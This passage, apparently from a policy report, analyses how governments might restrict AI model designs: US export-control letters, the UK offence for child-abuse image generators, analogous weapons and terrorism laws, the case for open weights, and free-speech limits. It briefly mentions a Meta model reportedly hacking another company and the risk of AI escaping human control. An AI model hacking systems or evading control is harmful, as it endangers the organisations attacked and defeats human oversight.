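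Because the controls exclude published information, licences also work only while the holder wants to keep the design private. In the United States, whether to publish is largely the developer's choice. China's draft could give the state that choice, depending on how officials handle new open releases.

### Unpublished orders and foreign staff

Is-informed letters are fast partly because they are secret. Neither of the Anthropic letters appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. When BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the public learned of it from a company's filing to investors. Other developers cannot easily tell which abilities would bring a similar letter, and customers cannot plan for one. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage American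 AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

One reason for some secrecy is that attackers could learn from a detailed public order which model to target and which safeguard had failed. But the government could keep those details private and still publish the general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing holding category for technologies that have no permanent classification yet, and publish the technical parameters that concern it, which would give developers a common standard. BIS would still have to define worrying abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, in terms a company can measure before release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November chip rule includes a new power for BIS to impose licence requirements by letter, so the rule does not settle the problem.

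Deemed exports pose another problem because foreign engineers do much of the work in US laboratories. After the June letter, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US laboratories from frontier models altogether, but that the industry persuaded them to leave the idea out of an executive order. Such a ban would use nationality to judge risk, so it would miss disloyal citizens and exclude foreign engineers who had worked on the models for years. Engineers who then went home would take their knowledge of the training methods with them.

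A licensing system can be more selective. 4E091 would have exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the allied countries on its list. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a published framework that applies stricter checks to more sensitive roles. Officials could build on a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the Anthropic letter, that directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by vetting staff.

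Such a framework would be useful even if BIS never again controlled a model directly. A tester who asks a model for help with a chemical weapon may receive an answer that is controlled technology. If the tester is foreign, the company may have made an unlicensed export by letting her run the test. Without clear rules, companies have a reason to keep foreign experts out of the safety tests where they could help most.

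Strict US controls could also send customers to foreign models. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. In July, while Mythos was still restricted, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. If the US refuses a licence, the foreign buyer may therefore still have a good alternative, unless China also begins to refuse licences. Low prices explain some of the demand for Chinese models, so these figures do not show that export controls caused it.

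## The case for criminalising possession of designs made for one harm

Export controls do not affect someone who keeps a dangerous design and never sends it abroad. Criminal law can apply to that person, and the United Kingdom has already created an offence for one kind of AI model. Supporters of this approach accept that most AI designs are dual-use and would ban only those built or altered for a single criminal purpose, because honest people lose almost nothing when such designs become illegal to own.

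### Section 72 and child sexual abuse images

UK law already made it a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not cover the models that produce them. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. That percentage implies only 13 videos the year before, so it reflects how new the problem is as well as its growth.

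Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A, which applies in England and Wales, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section bans making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Northern Ireland and Scotland have almost identical versions.

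The Act defines a "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it covers model weights. On a plain reading, it also covers a small add-on file that changes how a lawful model behaves, because the file facilitates the creation of images even though it cannot produce any by itself. A person who keeps the weights on his own server and lets customers type in requests is supplying a service, so the law applies to him even if he never hands over a file.

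A general image model falls outside the definition even if offenders misuse it, because its developer made it for something else. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But the Act has no separate exemption for them, so their protection depends on how courts read the words "made or adapted for use".

Prosecutors do not have to prove that a person charged with possession knew what the file was, but he has a defence if he proves that he did not know and had no cause to suspect. In English law, he normally has to show that his account is more likely than not to be true. A student who downloads two hundred models for a class project would have to convince a court that nothing about the illegal one, such as its name or the website it came from, should have made him suspicious. A person charged with possession also has a defence if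 someone sent him the file unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is open to a person charged with making or adapting an image-generator.

Other defences cover acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the work of the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Research and journalism have no defence of their own. The same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, allows a wider defence for written guides to committing abuse or making such images. A criminologist in Scotland who holds such a guide can plead a legitimate reason. If she held an image-generator, she would have to show that she was working to prevent or detect crime, or that she had permission to test it.

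Internet companies have more protection. A company that only carries or temporarily stores users' data commits no offence if it meets certain conditions. A website that hosts models is also protected if it did not know that a user had uploaded an image-generator and promptly removes the file once it does know. It does not have to inspect every upload. Managers who consent to or connive at an offence by their company are also guilty of it.

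### Permission to test, and the start date

To find out whether its model can produce child abuse images, an AI developer has to try to make it do so, which could itself be a crime. Lord Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that existing law blocked such tests or made them legally risky, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. The government therefore added a power to create a testing defence through regulations. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out tests, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government told the House of Lords that testers would face "rigorous conditions" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the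 regulations, according to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255, section 72 starts only when a minister makes regulations to bring it into force. In late August, the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. Ministers have since started other parts of the Act, so section 72's status may have changed. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), an article by a London law firm, gives 29 June as the start date for the whole Act, which is wrong for section 72. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), by another law firm, confirms that only some provisions began in June.

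The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) explains that possession is a continuing act under the Act's new pornography offences, so people had to delete banned images before those offences began. By the same reasoning, anyone who already has an image-generator when section 72 starts would commit an offence by keeping it.

### Three other offences built on information

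Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, to possess a document containing it, or to view it online. Prosecutors need not prove a terrorist aim, but courts require the defendant to have known what kind of information he had. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act specifically includes journalism and academic research. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is a much lighter burden for him than under section 46A, where he must prove his innocence.

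18 U.S.C. 842(p), a US federal statute, makes it an offence to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about how to do so. It does not cover possession. Prosecutors must prove either that the defendant intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or that he knew the particular person receiving it intended to use it that way.

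Several US states have passed laws on digital files for 3D-printing guns. Since 2018, New Jersey has banned distributing these files to anyone without a manufacturer's licence, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled on a challenge to that law. Colorado's 2026 law includes a ban on possessing the files with intent to use them to manufacture a gun or gun part unlawfully. A collector who keeps a file out of curiosity does not violate that ban.

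| Offence | Object | Act | Mental element | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A | A thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | No proof of knowledge needed for possession or supply | Ignorance without cause to suspect, for possession and supply; unrequested receipt, for possession; crime prevention and some official work | 5 years in prison |
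| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online | Knowledge of the kind of information, but no terrorist aim | Reasonable excuse, including journalism and academic research | 15 years in prison |
| US 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction | Teaching, demonstrating or distributing | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | None listed | 20 years in prison |
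| Colorado's 2026 law, possession rule | Digital instructions for making guns or gun parts | Possessing | Intent to manufacture unlawfully | None needed without that intent | Misdemeanour for a first offence, felony for later ones |

The less a law requires prosecutors to prove about the defendant's intentions, the more it depends on a narrow definition of the object. Section 46A requires the least proof of intention and covers the narrowest object. Section 58 covers a much broader object, so everyone who holds such information innocently has to rely on its "reasonable excuse" defence.

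### Why supporters think the ban costs little

A possession ban harms society by preventing lawful use. Banning a model trained on abuse images would prevent almost no lawful use, since hardly anyone except investigators and testers has a legitimate reason to hold one. Banning a popular general-purpose model would prevent an enormous amount. If a thousand of the billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models went to people who meant to commit serious crimes, a possession ban would cover about a million other downloads for each of those thousand.

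Criminalising possession lets police arrest someone who sells these image generators but never makes an image himself. It also lets them act before an offender has produced new pictures of a child, whereas the older offences required an image to exist.

In the same Act, Parliament took a different approach to AI "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids making and supplying these tools but not possessing them, and the maximum penalty is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool to make such pictures. The defendant has a defence if he took all reasonable steps to stop people from using it without the consent of the person pictured. These rules have been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate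 image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. The narrower offence fits the supporters' argument, because adults can consent to such pictures and the tools therefore have some lawful use.

### A model adapted for a weapons project

Weapons are a harder test of the argument. Suppose a chemist downloads a general-purpose open-weight model and trains it further on published papers until it gives useful advice on making a chemical weapon. He keeps the new weights on his laptop.

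Section 46A does not apply because it covers only abuse images, but its wording would also work for chemical weapons in this case. If Parliament created the same offence for them, the chemist would commit it by adapting the model, and anyone who later possessed his version would commit it too. The original model would remain legal because its developer made it for general use.

It is hard to prove what the adapted model is for, because a laboratory working on antidotes might train the same model on the same papers and end up with an almost identical file. This is rarely a problem with image-generators, because the training pictures are often illegal themselves and the output has no innocent use. With the chemistry model, a court would need other evidence, such as the chemist's messages or the description he posted with the file. Someone who received a copy later might have seen none of that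 evidence, yet under section 46A's wording he would have to prove that he had no cause to suspect its purpose.

Section 58 might already apply to the chemist if his project would help a terrorist. The papers he collected could be enough, depending on what they contain. To convict him for the model as well, a court would have to accept that a file of weights "contains" the information that the model can produce. Zhang and Henderson raised the same question about nuclear secrets. If a court accepted this, section 58 could also cover the original model, provided its answers were already useful enough, because the offence does not depend on why anyone built it. Millions of ordinary users would then need a reasonable excuse to own common software. Most would have one, but that defence is a poor way to protect them.

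Under 842(p), the chemist commits no offence while the weights stay on his laptop. He commits one if he gives them to a friend who he knows is planning an attack, assuming a court treats the weights as information about making the weapon. If he posts them online for anyone to download, prosecutors must show that he intended someone to use them for a violent crime, not just that he expected a stranger to misuse them. The same limit protects a company that releases a general-purpose model knowing that a few of its users may be dangerous.

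Colorado's rule covers only gun files, but its wording would adapt to AI more easily than section 46A's. A law against possessing a model with intent to make a chemical weapon would apply to the chemist if prosecutors could prove his plan. It would also apply to someone with the same plan who used an unmodified model, whom section 46A's wording would not cover. The antidote laboratory would commit no offence. However, police would need evidence of the plan before they could act, as they do with the US offence of possessing bomb components.

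The argument that a ban would interfere little with legitimate work therefore applies only partly to weapons. It supports making it an offence to adapt a model for a chemical or biological weapon, if prosecutors have to prove that purpose. It gives much less support to punishing everyone who possesses the adapted model, because some of them will be doing defensive work. It does not support a ban on possessing general-purpose models.

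### Re-creation and research

Critics point out that a person with a lawful model and suitable data can quickly replace a forbidden one. Bloomfield's co-authors showed this in biology by training Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had left out. Some offenders can trick an ordinary model into producing what they want without adapting it.

Supporters can reply that re-creating the design is also a crime under section 46A, and that many offenders would rather buy a model than build one. Closing down sellers should therefore reduce the number of abuse images. Each image prevented is a gain, so the law can be worthwhile even if skilled offenders carry on.

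This reply is weaker for weapons capable of mass killing, where a single success could be catastrophic. The people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to be able to adapt a model themselves. The threat of five years in prison will not deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. The offence would still give police grounds to arrest him before he obtained any materials, if they learned about the model in time.

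Researchers sometimes have to make a dangerous version of an open-weight model to find out how dangerous it could become, as the Evo 2 experiment did on a small scale. If an offence worded like section 46A covered biological weapons, a similar experiment might count as adapting a model for a forbidden use. The researchers could argue that they made it to test a safeguard or prevent crime, but they would be relying on a court to agree afterwards.

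The UK's answer is to authorise testing by approved organisations, which gives them legal certainty. This works best for large developers and established charities. A university group that discovers an unexpected weakness would have to seek permission before following it up, and ministers might never designate the group. Legislators could add a defence for academic research, as section 58 has. Some offenders would falsely claim to be researchers, but courts already have to judge such claims in terrorism cases. That risk seems acceptable for weapons-related models, because much of the useful safety work on them happens in universities.

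The Act treats general-purpose systems differently. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act lets ministers make regulations under the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. Those regulations would be aimed at AI services, and people could still lawfully keep a general-purpose model on their own computers.

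## The case for leaving AI designs free and regulating their use

The UK's offence for image generators leaves people free to own general-purpose models. Supporters of openness want governments everywhere to preserve that freedom and regulate how people use AI instead. They include university researchers, nonprofit developers, libertarians and some of the world's largest companies.

Many of them signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026 that urges US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed later, and Microsoft now counts more than 270 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer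 Simon Willison reads the letter as an attempt to head off a US ban and calls that concern reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5.

Some signatories also have money at stake, though their arguments could still be right. *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion piece, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access.

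### Outside scrutiny finds flaws

The oldest argument for openness comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble.

A cipher combines a method for scrambling messages with a key, a short secret that controls the scrambling. Many people use the same method, so someone will eventually leak it. Replacing the method is slow and expensive, whereas replacing a key is easy. A good designer therefore relies only on keeping the key secret and assumes that the enemy knows the method.

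Hall and colleagues argue that relying on secrecy gives people a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding their mistakes, though they concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. When the US standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers, it publishes all the candidates so that anyone can try to break them. Researchers who find a flaw in existing software usually tell its maker privately and publish the flaw once the maker has had time to fix it.

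Similar scrutiny of AI models has begun to produce findings. The nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes both the weights and the training data of its Olmo models. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used those data, plus copies of the models saved during training, to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Outsiders could not do the same study on a model whose developer keeps its data private. Hall and colleagues add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into the tools' weaknesses.

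However, the argument supports publishing more than weights. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has said that people who download an open-weight model still cannot see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. Developers could also get some scrutiny without publishing anything by giving selected researchers secure access, though they would then be choosing their own critics.

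### Where the security analogy breaks down

Publishing a cipher protects its users from outsiders, and the cipher is of little use to an attacker who lacks the key. With a dangerous AI model, the users themselves may be the threat. If a published model can help make a weapon, it gives an attacker that ability, and its developer has no key to withhold.

Released weights also differ from ordinary software in how they can be repaired. When a software company issues a patch, its customers have a reason to install it. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in weights it has released, it can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one and can strip out its safeguards. The signatories of Microsoft's letter accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

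Hagendorff described this problem in 2019. Security researchers delay publishing a flaw until a patch is ready, but for some dangerous AI methods there may never be a patch. He gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped selling it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through websites.

Hall and colleagues note a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in AI, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. In their own main example, organisations published viewing histories and census records with the names removed, and researchers then showed that they could identify the people in them. Organisations became more careful, but this flaw could not be fully fixed either, because nobody could recall the data already published.

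The analogy works best for mistakes that hurt a model's owner. A hospital whose diagnostic model performs badly for some patients wants outsiders to find the problem and will install a better version. The analogy is weakest for deliberate misuse, which is the reason for most of the proposed bans.

### Secrecy concentrates power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a different argument in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argues, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to fix the world's software.

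Events in June 2026 support part of this argument. After the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer would have kept it. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, likewise values open models as a protection against government interference with access to information. A ban on possession would remove that protection and let officials decide who could hold a capable model. Kembery, who supports some controls, also warns that over-regulation could entrench the values of a few actors.

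But the lawyer example depends on a court, where two sides argue before a judge. Someone who releases a virus faces no opponent at that moment, and even defenders with excellent AI need time to test and manufacture a vaccine. Meta's safety argument also relies on inequality between defenders and bad actors. Zuckerberg writes that those who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources, and he expects them to have more advanced models in some cases, so somebody would have to decide who counted as a defender.

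Critics on the left doubt that open weights would spread power very far. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that a few companies would still own the most powerful systems and their infrastructure. Jeremy Daly, a technology consultant, calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. The essay also appeared only days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. None of this refutes the worry about concentration. A downloaded model makes its user less dependent on one supplier, even if the user could never afford to train a rival.

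### The same design serves defence and medicine

A model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Meta says companies recently used open models to patch their systems when dealing with security incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Open models also help scientists design drugs, according to Zuckerberg, who cites the models of cells and proteins from Biohub, a research organisation he founded with his wife.

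Computer scientists have had this argument before, over encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Criminals use both, but Hall and colleagues report that security researchers overwhelmingly defended such tools because the same function protects journalists, dissidents and victims of abuse.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital fixes 95 before an attacker runs the same model. The attacker still has five left and may need only one. A large technology company might fix all 100 within days, while a hospital with old equipment might take months.

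This is a reason to give defenders a head start, as US officials did when they cleared Mythos 5 for operators of critical infrastructure. But a selective scheme tends to serve large, well-known organisations first. Small firms, and volunteers who maintain widely used software, may wait longer or never get access. An open model may be the only capable one available to them.

Meta admits there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. Zuckerberg observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious problems. That record is less reassuring if a lack of skill held them back, because AI might supply the skill. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices did not show that AI gave them this skill, but the trial was small and the models it tested are now old.

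### No definition is narrow enough

Opponents of bans also doubt that a legislature can define a dangerous design without covering much harmless work. Even Hagendorff, who wants researchers to hold back some results, thinks restricting foundational machine learning research is misguided because its methods have countless uses. He would consider limits only on very specific applied work, and thinks even those would be a problem for scientific freedom.

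The simplest definitions set a threshold for the amount of computing, but Kembery points out that a small model can have dangerous abilities and still fall below a threshold designed for the largest ones. Definitions based on how a developer made a model can cover too much. Distillation, for example, means training one model on another's outputs. Some companies may use it to copy a competitor's closed model, but Microsoft's letter describes it as a common way to improve and test models. A ban on possessing distilled models would cover models made for either purpose.

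A legislature could instead define danger by what a model can do, and ban any model that scores above a certain mark on a test. This is closer to what people fear, but users can change the result by retraining the model, as researchers did when they retrained the genome model Evo 2 on human viruses. If officials tested only the original weights, people could easily get around the ban by retraining a permitted model. Officials who also counted what someone could turn the weights into might have to ban many models that nobody had ever misused.

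The objection is therefore strong against a general ban on "dangerous" designs, especially one that punishes possession, but much weaker against offences as narrow as section 46A.

### Punishment, liability and guarded services

Regulating use starts with existing crimes. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits the same offence whether he used an AI model or wrote the attack himself, so prosecutors do not need a list of forbidden designs. Microsoft's letter similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

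Liability would put pressure on developers as well as users. A court could order a company to pay for harm it had caused by releasing a model carelessly, which would give companies a reason to test first. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model's weights are open, because one person may publish the model, a second remove its safeguards and a third use it in a crime. If the publisher had to pay for all the harm strangers did with its model, few companies would publish, and liability would work like a ban. A legislature could instead make the publisher pay only if it had skipped reasonable tests or ignored the results.

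Hagendorff notes that a company can also keep a model on its own servers, limit how often or how fast people use it, and forbid certain uses. He expects this to reduce abuse but not end it, and lists concentration of power as a side effect. Meta adds that AI companies should help police identify people who misuse their services, and should give the government early versions of new models so that engineers can fix important systems before the models are released.

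These safeguards do not affect a model on someone's own computer, so governments have to act at a later stage, for example by screening DNA orders. US policy on open models may be even looser. NDTV reports that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, open models are exempt from review even though a company cannot withdraw them after release, as it can a closed model.

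### Voluntary restraint

Some researchers would let scientists and companies decide what to publish but expect them to be more cautious. Hagendorff uses the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge too sensitive or dangerous to share. He proposes that researchers and journal editors assess the risks before publication. They could then publish the work in full, release it in stages, share it only with trusted recipients or keep it private.

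OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared the text generator would make disinformation cheaper. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, partner universities studied how people reacted to machine-written text and how someone might misuse it.

OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse". Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring was reliable, because it mainly watched online communities and could not see private plans. By then, other organisations were also offering public text generators, including Ai2, whose Grover system wrote fake news on any topic. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study one model, but it did not stop the public from getting the same ability elsewhere. The lack of visible misuse does not show whether the caution worked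 or was unnecessary.

Voluntary norms also work only if nearly everyone cooperates. Hagendorff quotes the typical response when mathematicians were asked whether they would publish a method for breaking common encryption: they would post it online immediately. Researchers build careers on publications, so a scientist who withholds a result may lose the credit to one who publishes it.

The leading AI companies now withhold much of their design information. OpenAI released some open-weight models in 2025, but like Anthropic and Google it keeps the weights of its best models private. Companies publish safety assessments of many models but generally keep their data and training methods secret. They do this largely to protect their products, so they could stop if publishing became more profitable.

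Meta has changed course more than once on releasing model weights. It published the weights of its Llama models, launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and returned to open releases in August with the smaller Muse Glimmer. It has also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This commits Meta more firmly than leaving each decision to executives would, but it doesn't bind other developers.

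### When punishment comes too late

Supporters of prohibition reply that punishing misuse fails when the harm cannot be undone, as with deaths in an epidemic. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers releasing a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

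Supporters of openness can answer that regulating use can stop an attack before it happens, because police can arrest people for planning one and suppliers can refuse to sell them materials. Prohibition could also cause lasting harm, since a government or company with sole control of very powerful AI might be impossible to remove. Openness also does not require a developer to publish everything. Zuckerberg himself said in 2024 that releasing a model openly might not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly, according to Fortune (2025).

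Like DNA screening, this approach works better against biological weapons than against software attacks, where there may be no purchase for the police to notice and little time for them to act. In both cases, there is still a strong argument for testing a model before anyone publishes its weights, because the developer cannot undo publication.

Regulating use fails if the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control, because there may be no criminal user to punish. Meta's solution is to distribute superintelligence so widely that people and institutions keep one another in check. Nobody has tested this with systems more capable than people. MIRI's researchers think even one superintelligence could be fatal, so they would be unlikely to consider many safer.

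## Whether free speech law and limits on agency power allow such rules

A legislature that restricted AI designs would still have to defend its law in court. In the United States, challengers would probably argue that a design is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Congress never gave the agency in charge the power to restrict designs. How well those arguments work depends on the design's form and on what the law forbids people to do with it.

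### Orders that stop publication in advance

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it takes place. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four and said that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent such restraints. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

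In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat these words as the legal test, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

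The government would have trouble meeting that test if it tried to stop a researcher from posting a cheaper method for training AI models online. The harm might well be irreparable, but the government would also have to show that it was direct and immediate. It would not be direct, because someone else would have to train a model with the method and then misuse it, and it would not be immediate, because training takes time. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what nuclear weapons had already done, a contrast with AI that Mark and Scher drew in 2025. The government has better evidence about AI now, because it has since acted against two models that can reportedly find unknown software flaws. But a court might not extend evidence about finished models to a general training method.

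An agency that classified AI research would still have to go to court to block its publication, or prosecute the researcher afterwards. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but newspapers could print them until a court ordered them to stop. Prosecution is not a prior restraint, so the Stewart test would not apply, but the researcher could still raise the First Amendment as a defence.

### Licences and levels of scrutiny

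A rule requiring people to get a licence before they speak is also a prior restraint, but courts accept some licensing systems if officials cannot use them to suppress speech they dislike. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from that case and later ones: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

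The June 2026 letters to Anthropic would do badly on this list if a court treated the models as speech. The Commerce Department published no standard for approval and set no deadline for its decisions. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual law on court review of agency decisions, although people can still bring constitutional claims. An approval system with published tests, a 30-day deadline and a quick appeal would be much easier to defend.

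Courts demand less of a licensing rule that regulates only when, where or how people speak, not what they say. The same distinction determines how closely they examine other speech laws. A content-based law, which singles out certain subjects or views, must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny and needs a substantial connection to an important interest. A ban on publishing methods for training models on virus data is content-based, while a rule that anyone who distributes a very large model must first protect it against theft is probably content-neutral.

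Mark and Scher expect a system for approving AI models to contain both kinds of rule. Testing whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon requires examining what the model writes. They would defend such tests as controls on dangerous conduct, but they advise legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny.

Speech restrictions sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare this training with releasing a dangerous open-weight model, because both give violent people resources they lack. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the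 court stressed that the law covered only help given in coordination with a listed group or under its direction, and did not restrict independent speech. Posting weights publicly is closer to independent speech. The case better supports a law against knowingly helping a terrorist group to use a model.

### Three rulings on computer code

These tests apply only if the design is speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, but three federal appeals courts considered the question about 25 years ago. A fourth, the Third Circuit, re-examined their rulings in its opinion of 12 February 2026, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

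Courts distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which software produces from source code and a machine can run. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method without an export licence. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers' source code is expressive because they use it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the opinion binds no court, although judges still cite it.

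*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules and another professor, who wanted to post encryption code to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. A court considers what the code can do only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without ruling on the export rules. Its decision binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

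In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had posted a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that code, even object code, can be speech when one programmer uses it to inform another. The court said that commands a person gives only to a computer are never speech. It upheld the ban on distributing the program because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any idea it conveyed. *Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

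The three cases, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", give developers limited help. Only *Bernstein* struck down a restriction, and that decision is no longer law. Other courts have since upheld limits on software. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 Arizona case against an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. The court refused to dismiss the charge on free speech grounds.

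### The Third Circuit and printed guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members want to receive the files, challenged New Jersey's ban on distributing such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. They argued that all computer code is protected expression.

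A unanimous three-judge panel disagreed. They held that code can be speech, but that a court cannot assume it is, because all code is functional. Whoever claims protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". To decide whether code is speech, a court should consider its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

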